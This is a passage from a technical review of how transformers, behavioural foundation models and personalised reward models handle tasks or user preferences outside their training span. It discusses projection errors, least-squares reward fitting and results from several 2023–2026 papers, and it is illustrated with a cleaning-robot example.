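| Half-angle φ of the training cap | Share of the sphere covered | Error at 175° from using the nearest task in the cap |
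|---|---|---|
| 15° | less than one in a million | 3.88 |
| 45° | 0.7% | 3.29 |
| 90° | 50% | 1.83 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.85 |

For the three smaller caps, returning the closest familiar task is worse than giving no information. A system that replaced a person's preferences with the closest familiar ones would often act against what that person wants.

Transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside their cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120° or more, the error was low everywhere, including on the far side of the sphere. With a noise variance of 0.25, the change came near 135°. It wasn't completely abrupt, since transformers trained on caps of 45° or more already beat the ideal Bayesian on tasks at 175°, though they were still far from solving them.

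Goddard and colleagues found the switch near 120° in three dimensions too, where a cap of that size covers only 75 percent of the sphere, so it doesn't seem to happen just because little of the sphere is left outside the cap. Changing the network's depth from two layers to ten didn't change the angle. A 90° cap already contains the exact opposite of every task outside it, so a network trained on that cap could cover the whole sphere by flipping a sign, but the transformers didn't learn to do this. The angle depends on the problem. It was about 135° for a classification task, and either 60° or 135° for small neural networks, depending on how the researchers drew the networks' parameters.

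They trained another 480 transformers, on 4 to 2,048 tasks each, to see how the size of the cap interacts with the number of tasks. Transformers trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a small cap could solve new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. Transformers solved tasks everywhere only if their training tasks were both numerous and widely spread.

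When examples are scarce, a transformer that works everywhere does worse than a specialised one on the tasks the specialised one was trained for. Fewer than ten examples can't determine ten weights, so it helps to know roughly where the task will lie. Transformers trained on small caps had learned where to expect it, and they beat ordinary least squares on short prompts about tasks in their cap, while the general ones performed about as well as least squares. People rarely supply many examples of what they want. A developer who tests on familiar customers after a handful of ratings would therefore choose the specialised network, and the test would not reveal that it fails on everyone else.

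### Projection onto the training span

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, simplified the problem enough to prove when a network generalizes beyond its training tasks and when it doesn't. They studied a single layer of linear attention, which is a transformer's basic operation with the nonlinear part removed. They drew the training tasks from subspaces, which are flat regions through zero, like the set of all customers who care only about speed and tidiness. In one version, all the tasks came from a single subspace with *r* dimensions. In the other, each task came from one of two such subspaces at right angles to each other. The tasks followed Gaussian distributions, so any positive or negative multiple of a task could come up.

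After training on the two subspaces, the best network of this kind can solve tasks at any angle between them, although no such task ever appeared in training. If *r* = 5 and there is no noise, their theorem guarantees an average squared error below 0.1 with 540 examples per prompt, where answering zero every time would give an error of 5. After training on a single subspace, a test task from a subspace tilted by an angle θ leaves an error of

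$$r \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

however long the prompts are. For *r* = 5 without noise, that is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at a right angle, where the network does no better than answering zero.

The proof follows what the network computes. It first multiplies each *x* in the prompt by its *y* and averages the results. Because the numbers in *x* are random and independent, this average approaches the true *w* as examples accumulate, whether or not *w* resembles any training task. The network then multiplies the average by a matrix that training has fixed. With long prompts, the best such matrix is the projection *P* onto the span of the training tasks, so the prediction becomes

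$$\hat{y} = x \cdot P w$$

If *w* lies in the span, *Pw* equals *w* and the prediction is right. Otherwise, the projection deletes the part of *w* outside the span. During training, any part of the average outside the span was sampling error, so deleting it improved the predictions.

Suppose such a network was trained only on customers who care about speed and tidiness, and is now given examples from the customer with the confidential files, whose weights are (1, 0, 2). Every routine in the examples comes with a number for privacy, and the averaging step correctly estimates this customer's privacy weight as 2. The next step sets that weight to zero, so the network returns (1, 0, 0) even though it has the right feature and good evidence about its weight.

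A small GPT-2 model, a full transformer with six layers, made the errors that the formula predicts. Kwon and colleagues also tried a version with curves, where *x* is a single number between 0 and 1 and *y* is a multiple of one of three cosine waves of increasing frequency. When they trained GPT-2 on the first wave alone, its error rose as the test curves moved away from that wave. When they trained it on all three waves, but with only one in any prompt, it could also predict mixtures of the three. They found the same pattern with polynomials.

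Two subspaces work better than one here because they have a larger span. By the same projection argument, a single Gaussian over all ten dimensions would do as well as two with five dimensions each. A follow-up, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), proves that a network trained on two subspaces also fails outside their joint span, and confirms this on GPT-2. The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, which is too strong. Ordinary least squares would solve the same noiseless tasks exactly from 20 of the 150 examples in each prompt. The limit came from the training tasks, which favored discarding directions outside the joint span.

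### Lying in the span does not guarantee success

Of the two sets of experiments, only the sphere experiment shows a network leaving the convex hull. The network in Kwon and colleagues' experiments fills a gap inside the hull. They allowed every positive and negative multiple of a training task, so weighted averages can reach the whole span. For example, (2, −1) is halfway between (4, 0) and (0, −2). An ideal Bayesian that knew of exactly two subspaces would still miss that gap if the examples were noisy, because it would gradually settle on whichever subspace fits better. Linear attention avoids this mistake because its best weights depend only on how much the training tasks varied in each direction and how those variations were correlated, so it can't distinguish two separate subspaces from one large one.

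The tasks in a cap span the whole space, however small the cap's angle. In two dimensions, a 15° cap contains (0.97, 0.26) and (0.97, −0.26). Their difference is (0, 0.52), and multiplying it by about 1.9 gives (0, 1), a task at a right angle to the pole. If a transformer could succeed on any task in the span of its training tasks, all twelve transformers trained on caps should have succeeded everywhere.

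Part of the explanation is that the theorem about the span needs long prompts, and how long depends on the training tasks. Suppose they have an average squared weight of λ in some direction and an average squared length of *T*. For noiseless prompts of *n* examples, the best linear attention network multiplies that part of a new task by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{T}{n\lambda}}$$

which is zero if λ is zero, and approaches one for any other λ as *n* grows. In a 15° cap in ten dimensions, λ is about 0.95 along the pole and only 0.006 in each direction at a right angle to it. With 50 examples, the network would keep 96 percent of a task's weight along the pole, but only 23 percent of its weight in any of the other directions. With 1,000 examples it would keep about 86 percent of the latter. A preference that was faint among the training customers can therefore come out much weaker than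 the new customer's examples support, even though it lies within the span.

This doesn't fully explain the results on the sphere. Linear attention treats *w* and −*w* alike, so after training on a 15° cap it should do well on tasks directly opposite the pole. Full transformers trained on small caps failed there, evidently because they had also learned which side of the sphere the tasks were on, which linear attention can't represent. A more capable network can therefore generalize less far, because it can learn more about the limits of its training data.

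The evidence suggests that transformers fail on tasks outside the span of their training tasks. Goddard and colleagues mention work by Hill, Eyre and Creager, who also found this failure on tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. Inside the span, the outcome depends on how strongly the training tasks varied in each direction and on what else the network learned about them. A company that wants to know whether its model can infer an unusual preference would therefore have to hold back some kinds of customer from training and test the model on them, because the model could fail even if its training customers span all the features.

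### More training can remove the ability

A network may learn to solve unfamiliar tasks and then lose the ability later in training. Below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, a transformer's predictions first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it, towards the Bayesian average of the training tasks. Above the threshold they kept moving towards ridge regression, even when the researchers trained a smaller version of the network four times as long.

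*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) gives a theory of this order of events for a related problem. Each training text is a random series of symbols from one of several hundred "topics", each with its own symbol frequencies. A general method, which works for any topic, is to count how often each symbol has appeared in the text so far and add one to each count. The specialised method depends on having learned the training topics. According to the theory, the general method becomes available early, and the specialised one only once the symbols seen in training outnumber the parameters that define the topics. With 512 topics and 32 symbols, there are about 16,000 such parameters. Transformers trained on this problem followed these predictions closely.

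Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, also found that the amount of data per task matters. They trained transformers mostly on three common tasks and split a tenth of the prompts among a growing number of rare ones. Adding rare tasks made the transformers better at new tasks. But with the amount of data per rare task held constant, the transformers no longer switched to general solutions over the range the researchers could test. Diversity may therefore help partly because it leaves the network too little data about any one task to specialise in it. If so, giving a preference model more data about the same few hundred customers could make it worse at predicting what new kinds of customer prefer, even as its error on the original customers kept falling.

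Yan and colleagues then found that a network's internal state for a familiar task was close to a weighted average of its states for the training tasks, with weights that followed the Bayesian probabilities. In networks trained on enough rare tasks, information about new tasks lay in directions almost at right angles to these states. Tests on the regression version indicate that a single network can contain both methods. Removing the directions for the common tasks eliminated 84 percent of what the network had gained from the examples on those tasks, and nothing on new ones. Removing the other directions eliminated 85 percent of the gain on new tasks and 3 percent on common ones.

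This suggests a way to detect unfamiliar targets, by checking whether the internal state lies among those for familiar tasks. But in networks trained on few rare tasks, the state for a new task still overlapped heavily with the familiar ones. The check would therefore be least likely to detect a new task in the networks most likely to return a familiar answer.

### Evidence from language models

The results are less encouraging when the new task differs in kind and not just in its weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained separate GPT-2 models on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, and tested each model on the other two kinds. Given enough examples, each model's error came close to that of the best-fitting function of the kind it had trained on. For instance, the model trained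 on linear functions fit a straight line to a quadratic one.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model on all three kinds of function (linear, quadratic and neural networks) and tested it on sums of a linear and a quadratic function. It did about as well as the best model trained on a single kind, the one trained on neural networks, so there was no sign that it had learned to add linear and quadratic functions together. Kwon and colleagues cite this work as a challenge to earlier claims about in-context learning, and point out that their own experiments stay within one space of functions, while Wang's combine different classes. However, the sums do lie in the span of the linear and quadratic functions. One difference is that a mix of three cosine waves is specified by three numbers, while each of these sums takes forty.

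Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, on an invented rule that sorts words into ten groups using a random linear function of the model's own numerical codes for the words. Even after many examples, the model's accuracy was close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. It did much better when the prompt already contained the same word with its label, so it only had to look up the answer. A GPT-2 model trained on this kind of task could solve it, so the task is possible for a transformer.

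Another of their tests shows silent projection directly in the model's output. The prompt gave examples of a familiar task, such as finding a word's opposite, but with the letters of each answer reversed. Llama-3-8B more often reversed the letters of the word it was given than those of the correct answer. Reversing a word is an unusual request, but it is more common than answering a question and then reversing the answer. The output looked like a sensible response to the examples but followed the wrong rule.

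Yan and colleagues tested twelve language models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on similar altered word tasks. In every model except Gemma-3-4B, the internal states for the altered tasks lay mostly outside the directions for the familiar ones. So these models represent an unfamiliar task differently, although that doesn't mean they solve it.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested that further step. Open models often encoded new meanings defined in the prompt but struggled to use them, even for simple predictions. The strongest closed reasoning models in the study couldn't reliably use new patterns either. Developers have released much stronger models since these tests in February 2026. The failure in the open models resembles what happens in linear attention, where the average over the examples contains the unfamiliar weight and the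 next step removes it. Nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

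## General-purpose control agents given an unfamiliar reward

The linear attention networks that Kwon and colleagues studied learned to project tasks onto a span because training favoured it, whereas engineers build this projection into behavioural foundation models. A behavioural foundation model is an agent, such as a simulated walking robot, that learns to act in its environment without any reward. When someone later supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, the model immediately returns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) without further training.

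A general-purpose control agent is given its reward as numbers, so it doesn't have to infer the reward from someone's choices. This makes it easier to see what goes wrong when the agent can't represent the reward.

### Policies prepared in advance

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) compares the main ways to build such an agent. Each method describes a state *s*, the agent's situation at one moment, by a list of *d* numbers called the features φ(*s*). Any list of *d* weights *z*, called the task vector, then defines a reward φ(*s*)·*z*, the same kind of weighted sum as for the cleaning robot's customers. During training, the software draws many random task vectors and learns a policy π_*z* for each, which should earn as much of the corresponding reward as possible. One neural network holds all these policies and takes *z* as an input.

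Successor features make this affordable. They add up the features that the agent can expect to meet if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows policy π:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s_1) + \gamma\,\phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\phi(s_3) + \dots\big]$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later moments count less. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the total future reward is the same weighted sum of the successor features, ψ·*z*. Computing this total for a new task vector therefore takes only a new multiplication.

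A related quantity, the successor measure, gives the expected number of visits to each state, discounted in the same way. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and summing over all states gives the total reward. Forward-backward representations, a popular method, learn an approximate successor measure and derive the features from it. In theory they can handle any reward, but Touati and colleagues point out that with *d* features, their policies are exactly optimal only for a *d*-dimensional family of rewards.

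The approach works fairly well. On 13 tasks, including walking, jumping and reaching goals in a maze, a forward-backward agent with good training data achieved 85 percent of the score of agents that learned each task separately from the same data with the rewards included. But the approach handles only new rewards, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such agents failed when the environment changed.

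### Least squares as a projection

To turn a new reward *r* into a task vector, the usual method takes a sample of states with their rewards (10,000 in most of Touati and colleagues' tests) and finds the weights with the smallest average squared error:

$$z_r = \arg\min_z \mathbb{E}\big[(r(s) - \phi(s)\cdot z)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi\phi^{\top}\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi\, r\big]$$

The agent then follows the policy for *z_r*. The reward φ(*s*)·*z_r* is the projection of *r* onto the span of the features, so it is the closest that any reward the features can express comes to *r* over the sampled states. The remainder, *r*(*s*) − φ(*s*)·*z_r*, is orthogonal to every feature, meaning that its product with any feature averages zero over those states.

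If *r* lies in the span of the features, the remainder is zero and a perfectly trained model returns the best policy. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite extreme, a reward orthogonal to all the features. Its projection is zero, so the agent gets no information about what to do.

Features that fully describe the state can still be poor at representing rewards. In Touati and colleagues' maze, the coordinates (*x*, *y*) determine where the agent is, but a weighted sum of *x* and *y* can only rise steadily in one direction, so it can't be highest at a goal in the middle of the maze. Agents with such features did not learn to reach the goals.

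### One valuable room among a thousand samples

Suppose the cleaning robot works in a flat with a kitchen, a hallway and a workshop in a row. It has two features, a constant 1 and its position, which is −1 in the kitchen, 0 in the hallway and 1 in the workshop. A customer values each minute of cleaning at 1 in the kitchen, 0 in the hallway and 3 in the workshop. These features can express only rewards that are linear in position, so they can't express this one, which falls and then rises. The workshop is usually shut, so it appears in only one of the 1,000 sampled states.

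| Room | Samples | True reward | Reward fitted by least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 500 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Hallway | 499 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Workshop | 1 | 3 | −0.96 |

Least squares fits the 999 ordinary samples almost perfectly but gives the best room, the workshop, the lowest score. With γ at 0.9, staying in a room forever is worth 10 times the room's reward. The fitted reward values the kitchen at 9.9 and the workshop at −9.6, so a robot starting in the hallway goes to the kitchen. Its true return there is 10, compared with 30 in the workshop. Any upward-sloping line would have sent it to the workshop, so the model could represent a reward that leads to the right policy, but the least-squares fit led to a different one.

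Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove a bound on the value that an agent loses by following the best policy for the fitted reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

$$\text{lost value} \;\le\; \lVert \Delta M \rVert_1 \cdot \lVert \Delta r \rVert_\infty$$

Here Δ*M* is the difference between the two policies' successor measures, added up over all states, and ‖Δ*r*‖ is the largest error in the fitted reward at any state. In the flat, the two policies spend all their time in different rooms, so Δ*M* is 10 + 10 = 20. ‖Δ*r*‖ is 3.96, the error in the workshop. The bound is therefore about 79, while the actual loss is 20.

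Although the bound is loose, it shows that the loss is zero if the fitted reward is exactly right, or if it is wrong but leads to the same behaviour as the true reward. Least squares addresses only the reward error, and it minimises the average error rather than the largest one, so it can fit the reward poorly in a rare but important state.

### Choosing a better point in the span

Nobody knows the best policy's successor measure in advance, so Tu and colleagues work with a substitute. They observe that good policies spend most of their time in high-reward states, and that rewards which rank states similarly tend to produce similar behaviour. The second observation is empirical, as they acknowledge, and there are exceptions. Their method, BLS, divides the samples into a high-reward group *G* and a low-reward group *N*, and adjusts *z* to minimise

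$$\log \sum_{s \in G} e^{-\phi(s)\cdot z} + \log \sum_{s \in N} e^{\phi(s)\cdot z} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s)\cdot z - \phi(s)\cdot z_r)^2\big]$$

The first term mainly raises the lowest fitted rewards in *G*, and the second mainly lowers the highest ones in *N*. The third keeps the fitted reward close to the least-squares solution, and λ controls how close. The adjustment takes about a second on one graphics card.

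In the flat, *G* would contain the one sample from the workshop. If λ is below about 3, minimising this formula tilts the line upwards, so the robot goes to the workshop. But the fitted reward is still a straight line, and it now ranks the hallway above the kitchen. If the workshop door were shut, the robot would wait in the hallway instead of cleaning the kitchen. BLS changes only *z*, so it finds a better point inside the span, but the customer's actual reward remains outside it.

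Tu and colleagues tested it on three sets of simulated tasks. One of them, OGBench, has mazes and object-handling tasks in which only reaching the goal counts. Across five sets of features, the average success rate there rose from 28.7 to 35.1 percent, with the largest gain, from 32.6 to 45.3 percent, for the TD-JEPA features. When the agents worked from camera images, the gains were mostly smaller, and one set of features barely improved (from 23.2 to 23.3 percent).

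On DMC, a collection of simulated bodies with graded rewards, BLS improved average scores across four sets of features on 18 of 20 tasks. Of the 80 combinations of task and features, 56 improved, 23 got worse and one stayed the same. A few gains were very large, such as a jump from 87 to 710 points on a task that involved reaching a corner.

BLS improved scores on 42 of HumEnv's 45 simulated humanoid tasks. Across five separately trained versions of the model, the average score relative to an expert's rose from 0.496 with ordinary least squares to 0.648 with BLS. A simpler fix, giving high-reward samples more weight in the regression, reached 0.613, so weighting alone achieved most of that gain. Starting from the weighted regression instead, BLS reached 0.700, so the ranking improves scores beyond what weighting achieves.

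### Widening the span

The customer in the flat needs another feature, such as the square of the robot's position, which is 1 at both ends and 0 in the hallway. With that feature, some weighted sum matches all three rewards exactly. But engineers have to choose the features before anyone knows what the rewards will be.

In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) train features to predict the next state's features from the current state's features and the agent's actions. This method alone made the features of different states increasingly alike during training. If two states have nearly the same features, only very large weights can give them different rewards, and those weights also magnify any error in the features. Jajoo and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the average of φφᵀ, where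 φ is the feature vector, towards the identity matrix, so that the features vary equally and don't duplicate one another.

The new features performed about as well as more complicated methods on 16 standard tasks, though individual scores differed a lot. They scored 733 on making a four-legged robot jump, compared with 567 for forward-backward features, but 493 on making a two-legged robot flip, compared with 977. They did better on data that covered a narrow range of behaviour, beating every rival on five of six tasks. The accompanying guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so it doesn't cover rewards that can't be written that way.

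Adding more features is not enough either. When Tu and colleagues increased the features from 50 to 500 in one maze, with the same number of reward samples, the success rate of least squares fell from 74 to 9 percent. BLS still reached 80 percent with the 500 features, so good policies were evidently available and least squares failed to select them.

Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the error from each source exactly in a small grid world of 104 states. As they added features, the error from projecting the reward fell to zero. But the model also had to represent good behaviour for a larger range of task vectors, which it did less accurately, and the total error stayed about the same.

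A different approach is to let the features depend on the reward. In *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024) compute the first few numbers of the task vector as usual, then use them to choose the features for the next few. For example, if the first numbers place the reward somewhere in the workshop, the later features can distinguish places within it. The rewards that the model can represent exactly then form a curved surface instead of a flat span. Performance improved by 15 percent in relative terms when a robot arm had to reach precise positions, and moderately on other tasks. Cetin and colleagues conclude that the range of representable rewards was not the main limit in the environments they tested.

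Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asks which features do best on average for rewards outside their span. The same features do best for three quite different families of random rewards, provided the agent stays close to a reference policy. People's preferences are hardly random, though, so these features may still leave out what a particular person cares about.

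### Learning the remainder from new experience

If the agent can try things out after it receives the reward, it can learn about the part that the projection removed. Sikchi and colleagues use the fact that the value *Q* of a policy, its total expected reward, splits into two parts:

$$Q_r = \psi \cdot z_r + Q_{\,r - \phi\cdot z_r}$$

The pretrained model supplies the first part. ReLA trains a small extra network to estimate the second part from new experience, then adjusts *z* to increase the total. LoLA skips the extra network and adjusts *z* based on the results of short trial runs. This requires a simulator that can return to earlier states. Across 64 tasks and four pretrained models, these methods improved performance by 10 to 40 percent within a few tens of episodes.

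ReLA can estimate value for rewards outside the span, but it changes only *z*, so the agent still chooses from the policies it had at the start. When Sikchi and colleagues searched those policies using the true reward, they consistently found better ones than when they used the reward fitted by least squares.

New experience helps only if it includes the rewards that the projection missed. On OGBench, Tu and colleagues gave ReLA and LoLA 20 episodes per task. ReLA succeeded 20.8 percent of the time and LoLA 27.7 percent, while least squares succeeded 28.7 percent of the time with no new experience. When only reaching the goal earns a reward, an agent that seldom reaches it has little to learn from. In the flat, the robot would start by going to the kitchen and could spend many episodes there without finding the workshop's reward, even though the original samples contained it.

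### A projection error that the system could report

This system can avoid silent projection, which the transformers could not. It has both the true and the fitted rewards for its samples, so it can compute the difference between them with little extra computation. If the difference is large, the user would know that the features can't express this reward.

None of the methods above reports the projection error to the user. The standard procedure returns a policy, and BLS returns only a task vector. ReLA trains on the remainder but gives no warning, however large it is. Di Ventura and colleagues computed the projection error, but to analyze the methods rather than to warn users. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes regression on reward samples as still the usual way to infer the task vector, and proposes a method intended to improve on it.

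A useful report would need more than the average error. In the flat, the fitted line explains 94 percent of the variation in reward across the samples, but the robot goes to the wrong room. A poor fit can also lead to the right behavior. Touati and colleagues give the example of a ring of places where the agent can step left or right, with just two features, the sine and cosine of its position. If only one of 12 places has a reward, the fitted reward explains just 18 percent of the variation. But it is highest at the goal and decreases steadily on both sides, so the agent takes the shortest route there.

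Checking whether the samples with the highest true rewards also have the highest fitted rewards would be more informative than comparing the largest errors, which are large in both cases. The ring passes this check, but the flat fails because its best room has the lowest fitted reward.

Even a careful report would cover only the states in the sample. If the workshop had been shut throughout, the line would have fitted the kitchen and the hallway perfectly, leaving no remainder. When the rewards are people's ratings, part of the remainder will also come from inconsistent ratings. Having people rate the same states twice would help to separate that part from the rest.

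A reward can also lie in the span and still produce bad behaviour, if the model never learned a good policy for it. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) introduced the humanoid model used in HumEnv. The model learned partly from recordings of human movement and performed poorly on tasks far from those recordings, such as movements on the ground. The remainder measures how well the features express the reward, so it can be small even when the model can't carry out the movement.

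Users will rarely have thousands of rewards ready. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) consider an agent that has to discover the reward as it acts, for example from a user's direct feedback. Their agent tracks its uncertainty about *z* and chooses policies that should reduce it. It calculates this uncertainty from the features of the states it has visited, without using the observed rewards. The more strongly a feature has appeared in those states, the more certain the agent is about that feature's weight. The agent therefore becomes more certain as it explores, even if no weighted sum of its features fits what the user wants. After a thousand visits to each of the three rooms, the cleaning robot would be almost certain of the slope of its line, even though no straight line fits the three rewards.

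## Personalised reward models that describe new users through old ones

Engineers choose a behavioural foundation model's features before anyone supplies a reward. Developers who want a chatbot to suit each user can instead learn the features from people, by finding a few ways in which existing users differ and describing each new user in those terms. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that a separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers to perform as well as one built from shared features.

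A common starting point is LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, which Bose and colleagues published in 2025. A pretrained model turns each response *y* into a list of 4,096 numbers, its embedding *e*(*y*). LoRe then learns *K* directions *v* in that space. Each direction defines a basis reward, *e*(*y*)·*v*, and a user's own reward is a weighted mix of them:

$$r_u(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\big(e(y)\cdot v_k\big), \qquad w_{u,k} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k} = 1$$

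Users differ only in their weights *w*. The number of basis rewards, *K*, is called the rank, and keeping it low greatly reduces how many numbers are needed to represent every user's rewards. A thousand users and 10,000 responses have ten million separate rewards, but with *K* = 8 these can be computed from only 8,000 weights and eight scores per response.

For a new user, the software fits only the weights, using that user's first few choices, so the inferred reward always lies in the convex hull of the basis rewards. That hull can be somewhat larger than the hull of the existing users' rewards, because training may place the basis rewards further out than the reward of any existing user. But training optimises the basis rewards only to fit existing users, not to capture preferences that none of them had.

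The rule about weights is optional. Barreto's and Shenfeld's teams proposed the same architecture at about the same time and let the weights take either sign. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which uses personalised reward models as members of a jury, starts from LoRe's basis but relaxes the rule, so one user can put negative weight on something another values.

### Someone who dislikes what others like

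Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured how much the rule matters. Their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), allows negative weights and splits each user's weights into two parts:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

The first part is the same for the whole population, and the second describes how user *u* differs from it. A penalty on the size of each part makes the model less likely to memorise its training data.

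The first test used 60 invented users. Each liked a few of ten concepts and disliked a few others, and all of them judged responses from the same pool of 1,200. Users disagreed about which response was better in 37 percent of the response pairs. With a single basis reward, LoRe correctly predicted 50.9 percent of the choices on new prompts, which is about chance, and RBD predicted 89.0 percent. With two, LoRe reached 88.8 percent.

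If there is only one basis reward, LoRe's rule fixes every weight at exactly 1, so all 60 users get the same reward. RBD can give an enthusiast a weight of 2 and a critic a weight of −2. A second basis reward lets LoRe do nearly the same thing, by learning some direction *v* and its opposite, −*v*. A user with weight *t* on the first and 1 − *t* on the second then has the reward

$$t\,v + (1 - t)(-v) = (2t - 1)\,v$$

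which is 0.8*v* at *t* = 0.9 and −0.8*v* at *t* = 0.1. Eldagla and colleagues write that the two methods now cover exactly the same rewards. That is slightly too strong, because LoRe's weights can't produce anything longer than *v*. But length only affects how consistent a user's choices are, and training can make *v* as long as it needs to be.

In general, LoRe needs one more basis reward than a method with signed weights. For example, the cleaning robot's customer who likes speed and hates having their desk tidied has weights (2, −1) on those two features. If LoRe has basis rewards at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (−10, −10), weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 describe this customer exactly.

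But LoRe would learn the third basis reward only if some existing customers disliked something. If they all liked speed and tidiness to varying degrees, signed weights could still describe the first customer who disliked tidying, and LoRe probably couldn't. The rule should matter most for newcomers in this case, which the experiment doesn't test because all 60 users were in the training data, dislikes included. Only the prompts and responses were new.

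### No measurable gain with real people

Eldagla and colleagues then used Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by about 15,000 people in five countries. They used 200 people with at least 50 usable choices each (median 225). The per-user terms changed accuracy on held-out choices by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. RBD beat the pretrained reward model it started from by 3 percentage points, but the whole gain came from the part of the model that all users share.

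LoRe did 3.2 points worse than the pretrained model. It predicted 99.5 percent of the choices it had trained on and 61 percent of the others, so it had mostly memorised its training choices. RBD predicted 72.5 percent of the choices it had trained on and 67 percent of the others. Its advantage on real people therefore came from the penalties. There was no sign that negative weights helped. With one basis reward, RBD can change its predictions for a person only by reversing the shared direction, which it did for 13 of 1,000 fitted users.

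The researchers removed the penalty on the per-user terms because it could have suppressed a real effect, but the terms still added nothing. The terms also didn't help for the 37 people with at least 250 choices each. Results were similar on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, where a direction fitted to one person predicted another person's choices about as well as that other person's own direction did.

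To test newcomers, they trained on 140 of the Community Alignment users and fitted only δ for each of the other 60.

| Choices from each newcomer | Accuracy with the shared direction | Accuracy after fitting δ | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Fitting made the predictions worse on average at every size. The drop at five choices is about as large as the variation between the three runs, so it is only weak evidence of harm. A handful of choices contains a lot of noise, which δ fits.

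The shared direction, on the other hand, worked as well for newcomers as for the people it was trained on, but it didn't carry over to the other dataset. A direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8 percent of the Community Alignment choices, while the pretrained model predicted 63.6 percent. The people, prompts and responses all differed between the two datasets, so it is hard to know which was responsible.

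### What the planted preferences rule out

These datasets may contain little individual structure. People may mostly agree about which response is better, and much of their disagreement may be inconsistency that would not recur if they were asked again. It is also possible that the structure exists but RBD can't find it with these embeddings and this many choices.

The results for invented users show that RBD can find individual preferences in some conditions. These users' own directions predicted their choices 40 points better than other users' directions did. The researchers also planted a preference in PRISM. They picked a direction in the embedding space, removed users' existing preferences along it, and gave two groups of users opposite preferences. With 15 choices per user, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. The small number of choices per person in PRISM therefore can't by itself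 explain the null result, at least if people's real preferences differ as simply and strongly as the planted ones.

The planted preference was also very strong. Even at its weakest, it was half as long as the median difference between two responses' embeddings. In 4,096 dimensions, the component of such a difference along a random direction is typically only 1/64 of its length, so for the random directions in the test, the planted signal was about 32 times the usual size. The researchers report no results for weaker signals, apart from no signal at all, so a mild preference for shorter answers could easily have gone unnoticed.

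It was also simple, with two camps at opposite ends of one axis. The 60 invented users were not much more varied in practice, since a single basis reward with positive and negative weights predicted 89 percent of their choices. If real people differ in many small ways, neither control gives much evidence about whether RBD would detect those differences.

A more serious gap is that both controls planted preferences as directions in the embedding space, so they can't reveal a preference that the embeddings fail to record. The embeddings came from a reward model that scores responses the same way for everyone. Barreto and colleagues refitted the last layer of such a model to each new user, and it did no better than with no adaptation. When they instead learned the features from data that recorded which rater made each choice, the model predicted about 70 percent of new users' choices after ten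 examples. Those users were artificial, with likes and dislikes over 13 features such as length and the number of adverbs, so the result doesn't show that real people's differences are recoverable. But it does suggest that frozen embeddings from a model that ignores differences between users might produce a null result even if those differences were recoverable.

Eldagla and colleagues accept most of this and limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover with this representation and these data. The controls make it unlikely that PRISM's users split into two groups with strongly opposed tastes along an axis that the embeddings capture, but users' tastes could still differ in weak, scattered or unrecorded ways.

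A method can predict choices well without having found the right preference. Even among the invented users, RBD's direction for a person was closest to that person's true direction only about half the time. When the researchers divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each, the two directions differed considerably (a cosine of 0.37, where 1 means identical), yet their scores on held-out choices had a correlation of 0.92. The data determine how the shared reward ranks responses like those in the survey but leave much of the direction undetermined, so the two versions could rank other kinds of responses differently.

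### LoRe's published accuracies

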